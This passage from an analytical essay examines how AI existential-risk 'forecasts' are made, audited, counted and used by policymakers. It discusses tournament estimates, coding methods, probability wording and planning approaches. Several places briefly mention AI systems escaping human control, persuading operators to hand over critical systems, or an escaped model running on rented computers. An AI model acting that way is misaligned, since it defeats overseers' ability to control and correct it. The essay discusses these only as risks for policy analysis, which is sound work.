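The 72 violations are 81% of the principles that Green and Armstrong rated, but 57% of those they considered relevant. The percentages differ only because the first excludes relevant principles that they lacked the information to rate.

The raters were also the authors, and both had helped develop the checklist. They invited outside experts to do their own audits, but none had done so by publication. The two raters' initial average scores were almost identical, at −1.37 and −1.35, but they could have reached similar averages while disagreeing about many individual principles.

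The IPCC calls its results projections, so Green and Armstrong also had to consider whether they were forecasts. They counted 37 uses of "forecast" and its derivatives in the chapter, and 90 of "predict", and concluded that the IPCC does make forecasts. But a chapter on testing climate models may use those words for many things, including weather forecasts and other people's work. They also pointed out that experts had named the IPCC report as the most credible source of "forecasts", but the survey question had already used that word.

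Climate scientist Gavin (2007) responded on the blog RealClimate in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*. He objected that the scores were subjective and that Green and Armstrong seemed to have read only one chapter of the report and consulted none of the modelling groups. They had also marked the models down for lacking tests on new data. According to Gavin, modellers had tested them on climates from thousands of years ago and had correctly forecast the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. He also argued that such scores are falsely precise. He rated Green and Armstrong on six principles he made up and reported an average of −1.66, but the six scores average −1.33.

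The audit's worst mistake was its conclusion that claims of future warming had "no more credence" than claims of future cooling. Poor forecasting procedure would be a reason for less confidence in a result, but it isn't evidence that the opposite is equally likely, and the physical evidence for warming does not depend on a checklist. The world has continued to warm since 2007. Readers of an audit of AI risk papers could make the same error if they took missing forecasting methods as evidence that AI is safe.

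A second audit led to a similar dispute. In *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2008) examined two of nine US government reports on the future of polar bears. They judged that one had properly applied 15% of the relevant principles and the other 10%, and called the forecasts "unscientific and inconsequential to decision makers". In *Rebuttal of "Polar bear population forecasts"*, Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues (2009) replied that every claim in the audit was mistaken or misleading and that the principles were "too ambiguous and subjective" for auditing scientific work. Some of them had written reports that failed the audit, so neither side was a neutral judge. The climate audit nevertheless reached a US congressional hearing, in a report that Green and Soon helped write.

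*Beyond ecosystem modeling*, an article on the data and software that ecologists share, observes that most ecological forecasts are long-term, such as projections to 2100. As a more direct way to improve forecasting, it recommends near-term forecasts that researchers can test and update as observations arrive. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* draws on a contest for such forecasts and defines forecasts as predictions "with specified uncertainty". A single number for 2030 with no range around it would not meet this definition.

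Testing forecasts against events is better than grading them on a checklist, because the events don't depend on a rater's opinion. AI researchers can test forecasts of benchmark scores or reported incidents this way. For harms that may be decades away, the most anyone can do now is count methods.

### How to count properly

A useful count would cover only works that call their own claims about AI risk "forecasts" and record how many lack each of the three practices. Estimating the share of all AI risk papers with this problem would require a much larger search, because researchers would also have to find every paper that doesn't use the word.

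The search should combine terms for AI and harm with "forecast", "superforecast", "predict" and "projection". Many results will be irrelevant, since "AI" and "forecasting" also occur together in papers on using AI to predict the weather. For the wider question, the researchers would need terms such as "likelihood" and "how likely". Otherwise they could miss papers such as *Extinction of the human species*, which has "how likely" in its subtitle. They should search journals, preprints and research organisations' websites, and report the results for each separately.

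Screening will remove most of what the search finds. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* started with 1,781 documents and kept 86, fewer than one in twenty. A count of forecasting language should include only AI risk studies whose authors apply a forecasting word to their own claims, not those that only quote someone else's forecast. The researchers should also grade individual claims rather than whole papers, because a single textbook chapter can contain both a scored forecasting contest and a story with no dates.

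Two coders should then grade every claim without seeing each other's answers. Neither should have written any of the papers or have a stake in the result. They need more than "yes" and "no":

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The authors did it | The tournament's use of medians |
| Absent | The authors could have done it but did not | The missing dates in most of the "super-forecasts" |
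| Not reported | Readers cannot tell | A panel estimate with no explanation of how the authors combined the answers |
| Not needed | The practice does not apply | A combining rule for one person's estimate |
| Impossible for this question | Nobody could do it | Scoring a forecast of human extinction |

The last code matters most for fairness, because nobody can have a track record on extinction.

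Suppose coders find no accuracy record in 60 of 100 papers, and 20 of those 60 are only about extinction. A crude count gives a failure rate of 60%. Excluding the 20 extinction papers gives 40 out of 80, or 50%. But those papers could still have reported a record on other questions, as the tournament's organisers did, so coders should note in a separate column whether they do.

Whether a question is resolvable is partly a matter of opinion. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers hired outside forecasters to judge whether questions written by an AI system could be resolved. They also had an expert try to work out the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions, and the expert had to void three. Coders could likewise take a sample of past forecasts and try to establish what happened.

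The researchers should publish how often the coders agreed, corrected for luck. Suppose each coder marks "no accuracy record" for 90 of 100 papers, and they give the same answer for 88 papers. That sounds excellent, but two people who assigned those marks at random would agree on about 82% of papers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

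kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.33 is low enough that the coders would need clearer instructions before anyone relied on their results.

The size of the sample limits the precision of the answer. If the researchers draw 100 eligible papers at random and find a mismatch in 60, the 95% margin of error is:

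1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.096

The true rate would then probably lie between about 50% and 70%. That would show that the problem is not rare, but would barely establish that it affects a majority. Halving the margin of about ten points would take 400 papers, and there may not be that many. But if only 120 papers were eligible and the researchers coded 100 of them, the margin would shrink to about four points, because only 20 papers would remain unread. Both margins cover only random sampling error, not papers that the search missed or the coders misjudged.

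## How policymakers weigh these numbers

Loosely calling an estimate a "forecast" affects public policy only if officials see the estimate, trust it more because of its label or its number, and decide differently as a result. Forecasts about AI reach officials, and researchers have tested how officials respond to probabilities in general. The evidence that an AI risk estimate has changed a government's decision is much weaker.

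### Where the estimates have appeared

Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, gave her "p(doom)" as 15%. The term is slang for a person's probability that AI leads to disaster, with no agreed definition of the disaster or date by which it would happen. Khan considered her figure optimistic. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts. They would reserve the word "techno-optimist" for someone with a figure of about 0.015%, a thousand times lower. Even when a senior regulator uses such a number, people can therefore disagree about how much danger it implies.

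Other politicians have repeated warnings without numbers. According to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned the European Parliament in 2023 of the "risk of extinction from AI". She was echoing a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gives no odds, so fear of extinction can influence politicians even when nobody presents it as a forecast. The center also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests and make AI companies liable for harm, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024.

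The governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned a regular scientific assessment of AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that a clear understanding of the risks will allow institutions to "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood".

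In a pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, while superforecasters gave 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This figure is presumably the superforecasters', since the specialists' estimate was already 20%.

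Bengio and colleagues give no probability in their section on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it except at extreme cost. They report that some experts find such scenarios implausible and others consider them likely enough to deserve attention. Omitting a probability is defensible because published estimates differ widely and nobody can check their accuracy yet. But a minister cannot tell whether "likely enough to deserve attention" means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, so cannot act in proportion to the likelihood.

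People with different views of forecasting worked on the assessment. Kapoor belonged to the writing group, Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Malcolm Murray, who led the cyberattack modelling, was a chapter lead.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also gives its main warning in words rather than numbers. Its executive summary states that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is compatible with any probability above zero.

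### A cost-benefit study that used tournament forecasts

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024, first released in 2023) uses forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in a cost-benefit analysis of speeding up science. Clancy, who worked for Open Philanthropy rather than a government, weighed the gains in wealth and health from faster science against the risk that it could let terrorists design deadly new viruses sooner. The analysis leaves out risks from advanced AI because a few large companies, rather than the universities that the study is about, drive progress in AI.

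Clancy calls the tournament's forecasts "the gold standard for estimating the future risks of biocatastrophes" because many participants had forecasting records, access to experts and incentives to do well. Clancy adds that the forecasts are not necessarily correct. The reasons for trusting them are less convincing for civilisation-ending events, because nobody has a record of forecasting those.

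In Clancy's model, if there is no danger of civilisation ending, science remains worthwhile as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people a year, or roughly 12 million at today's population. The forecasts of both superforecasters and experts imply far fewer deaths, so their disagreement does not affect this result.

When the model includes extinction risk, its answer can depend on whether one accepts the experts' or the superforecasters' forecasts. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the experts' figure should oppose faster science if they value humanity's future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, they would have to value the future vastly more to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards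 the superforecasters, but readers who prefer the experts' forecasts can use the same model and get the opposite answer.

### How officials respond to probabilities

Many people in national security prefer vague language because they fear that precise probabilities will bias analysts or the officials they advise. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. However, quantifying their own judgements made the professionals more overconfident, especially if they were poor at estimating probabilities.

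Officials' decisions about AI are hard to predict from these results because officials may disagree about which action is risky. One who reads that AI has a 3% chance of causing human extinction might think it risky to let companies release more powerful models, while another might think it risky to halt a profitable industry because of a number that nobody can check. Both might ask for more research, but they would favour opposite policies in the meantime.

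Officials can also learn to judge uncertainty better. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. However, getting better at estimating probabilities may not make officials better at interpreting other people's estimates.

Officials often receive probabilities as words instead of numbers, and the choice of words affects what they understand. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) compared the lists of probability words used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence with lists built from evidence about how people interpret such words. People understood the evidence-based lists better.

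These studies test numbers, probability words and training, but not whether officials trust an estimate more when it is labelled a "forecast" or a "superforecast", or when they learn about the forecaster's record. The claim that the label itself misleads policymakers is therefore plausible but unproven.

A direct test would be simple. Researchers could show officials the same 3% estimate, randomly labelled as an opinion, an expert survey result, a forecast or a superforecast, and ask whether they would rely on it. If 50% would rely on the "opinion" and 60% on the "forecast", detecting the difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about this many people per label:

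(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

Testing four labels would require about 1,540 officials, fewer than Friedman recruited. Adding the forecaster's actual track record to half the descriptions would show whether that information weakens the label's effect, but this would require a larger sample.

### From numbers to decisions

Survey experiments record what officials choose in hypothetical cases, where mistakes have no consequences. In real cases, it is difficult to tell whether an estimate influenced a decision, because ministers may quote whichever estimate, high or low, supports the view they already held on regulating AI. To show that an estimate had influenced a decision, a researcher would need something like successive drafts of the policy, or records of what ministers intended before seeing the estimate.

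Officials may also ignore forecasts. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers "have historically underused forecasts", partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would affect the outcome. If this is right, forecasts have less effect on policy, good or bad, than either careful forecasters or critics of misleading labels expect.

Probabilities are most likely to affect decisions when a rule requires them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. For example, dividing each median forecast of AI-caused extinction from the 2022 tournament by the number of years it covers gives an approximate annual risk to compare with the rule's likelihood threshold.

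| Forecast | Approximate annual risk | Above 1 in 100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.0001% by 2030 | 1 in 8 million | No |
| AI experts, 0.02% by 2030 | 1 in 40,000 | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | Yes |

The superforecasters' estimate passes the test when averaged over the century but fails it for the years up to 2030. An official applying the rule to the near future would therefore include or exclude the risk depending on which group they believed. This is an illustration, not an account of how British officials assessed AI.

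### Can a guess justify a law?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use probabilities of existential risk from AI to justify policy at all. They argue first from legitimacy, writing that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who predicts the winner of a horse race does not have to give reasons, because nobody has to act on the prediction. But a company has to obey a government that forbids it to release an AI model, so the government owes it an explanation.

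The forecasters have to provide that explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think the forecasters have an adequate one. They read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament had written down and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI system could persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control. They see nothing wrong with speculating, but they don't think it justifies a costly restriction.

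They also worry about what happens when officials put these numbers into a cost-benefit calculation. An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people. A 1% chance of this amounts to 8 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify halting AI development. A 0.01% chance amounts to 80,000. If forecasters cannot explain why the right figure is 1% and not 0.01%, the calculation makes their guess look more reliable than it is.

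Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on the economy, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But they warn that a precise question may not measure what officials care about. The combined forecast of more than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would reach "parity" with humans before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

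The best objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, raised by a reader in a comment below their essay, is that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. They assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is also a judgement about an unprecedented future, and no track record supports it. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk were high.

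Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of legitimacy does not clearly favour inaction either. A government that allows companies to build a technology that might kill everyone exposes people to danger on the assumption that the technology is safe enough, and reasonable people can reject that assumption too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. This is a widely held political principle rather than a finding about AI, and someone who cares more about protection from harm could place the burden on the developers.

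The argument against relying on these numbers is strongest when an official justifies a burdensome law with a number alone. It is weaker when the official also presents evidence, such as tests of what an AI system can do, or when the measure imposes little burden. A duty to report accidents needs much less justification than a ban on publishing models.

### The case for stating the number

Defenders of quantified judgement reply that officials cannot avoid guessing about the future, and that vague words only hide their guesses. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has judged its probability, but nobody else can tell what probability the official has in mind. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common phrases, their answers differed widely for many of the phrases. Two ministers could therefore agree that an AI disaster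 is "unlikely" while one means 30% and the other means 1%.

Numbers also show how a judgement changes. On 28 January 2022, US President Joe Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December, 45% by the day of Biden's remark and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone can score those forecasts against the outcome, but "distinct possibility" would have seemed about right whether or not Russia invaded.

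The case for numbers is convincing on questions that will soon have answers. It is weaker for extinction, where a number makes the forecaster's belief clear but nobody can hold the forecaster accountable for being wrong. In experiments by Friedman and colleagues, people who put numbers on their own judgements also became more overconfident, which is another reason for care.

A more practical objection is that clearer numbers may achieve nothing if officials don't use them. Defenders can answer that forecasters should ask more useful questions, particularly about what would happen under different policies. An ordinary forecast already includes a guess about how governments will behave, which can make it dangerous to act on. Suppose forecasters think there is a 90% chance that governments will impose strong safeguards on AI. They put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% with the safeguards and 10%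 without them. Their overall forecast is:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%

The overall forecast is 1.45% because the forecasters expect governments to adopt safeguards. Without safeguards, they would put the risk at 10%. A minister who saw only the 1.45% might decide that the safeguards were unnecessary. Officials need separate forecasts with and without the safeguards, and need to know whether the forecasters think the safeguards cause the difference.

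### Planning without a single number

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, argue that officials should use forecasts to structure their planning but should not optimise their plans for any one estimate. Their advice is about forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but much of it also applies to forecasts of catastrophic risk.

Some researchers advise planners to choose plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and for which preparation is inadequate. They also advise officials to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. One suggested trigger is AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks without human help, and another is AI automating more than half of AI research.

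Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials tie security measures to what AI systems can do, and adjust employment policy as effects on jobs appear. They rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, but rate specific predicted dates for AGI low. Officials could therefore take the general shift towards earlier dates seriously without relying on any particular year.

This approach still relies on probability. Governments cannot prepare for everything, so deciding that a scenario is "plausible" enough to spend money on involves judging how likely it is, and nobody can challenge that judgement unless it is stated. The approach also requires enough time to respond after a trigger occurs, which Sarma and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic if AGI arrives within a few years.

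Mengesha and colleagues go further and propose planning without likelihoods. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that those preparing for it did not anticipate a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. In their method, planners collect scenarios that differ as much as possible, then ask which government powers and resources would help in each. Responding to an escaped AI model running on rented computers, for instance, would require someone to detect it and someone with legal authority to have the computers shut down.

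In a pilot, the team found that most ways of setting priorities favoured the same few capabilities, especially mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If this finding holds, governments could start preparing before they agree on the odds. The evidence is thin, since the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each received at most two ratings, and the team did most of the rating itself. The method also ranks capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they help, which implicitly gives a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one.

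### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and confidence is how well supported the estimate of that chance is. For example, a person might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to one of two unfamiliar tennis players winning a match. They have good reason to be confident in the coin estimate, which no ordinary information would change, but they have almost no basis for the tennis estimate and might raise it to 90% after learning that the player is a professional.

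Climate scientists and US intelligence analysts report likelihood and confidence separately. The IPCC's guidance defines a scale of likelihood terms, each with a range of probabilities. It also defines five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, which reflect the quality and consistency of the evidence. US intelligence analysts have their own likelihood scale and usually describe confidence as low, moderate or high. Their rules forbid them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse "high confidence" with "high probability".

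The two likelihood scales show why words alone are not enough. The table applies each scale's main terms to four estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's work.

| Estimate | IPCC term | US intelligence term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, extinction caused by AI by 2100 (superforecasters) | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) | None, since the scale starts at 1% |
| 3%, the same event (AI experts) | Very unlikely (0–10%) | Almost no chance (1–5%) |
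| 12%, AI catastrophe by 2100 (AI experts) | Unlikely (0–33%) | Very unlikely (5–20%) |
| 62%, major AI-driven event by 2050 (2026 expert panel) | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Likely (55–80%) |

Officials in climate policy and intelligence use "very unlikely" for different ranges of probabilities. When applied to extinction, the phrase could also sound like a reason to stop worrying, although few governments would accept a 3% chance of everyone dying if they believed the figure. Authors should therefore give the number beside the phrase.

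In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) observe that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor use two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's criteria to judge forecasts of existential risk from AI: whether the estimate has a sound basis in evidence, and whether reasonable people's estimates fall within a narrow range. They conclude that the forecasts do poorly on both.

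An analyst following the practice of climate and intelligence reports would assign low confidence to the AI experts' estimate of 3%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range, and the experts had neither past cases nor a tested model to work from. Low confidence would mean that their evidence does little to rule out a much higher or lower figure, not that the risk is low.

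### What to print beside the number

An official who reads only "experts put the risk of extinction at 3%" learns none of this. A paper could give the most important facts in a short table.

| What to state | For the 3% estimate |
|---|---|
| The event and the deadline | AI reduces the world's population below 5,000 by 2100 |
| When people answered | June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT |
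| Who answered | About 30 AI specialists willing to spend months on the subject |
| How the authors combined the answers, and how far they differed | Median, with the middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| What the answers assume about policy | No particular policy, so they include each person's guess about what governments will do |
| What evidence supports them | Mostly personal judgement |
| Record on similar questions | None on extinction, and only a short record on nearer events |

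The row on policy is the easiest to overlook, but officials may need it most, because the forecasters had to guess what officials would do. Two sentences are enough for a press release or ministerial briefing: "In 2022, about 30 AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with half of their estimates between 0.25% and 12%. Confidence in this estimate is low because it relies on personal judgement about an event with no precedent."
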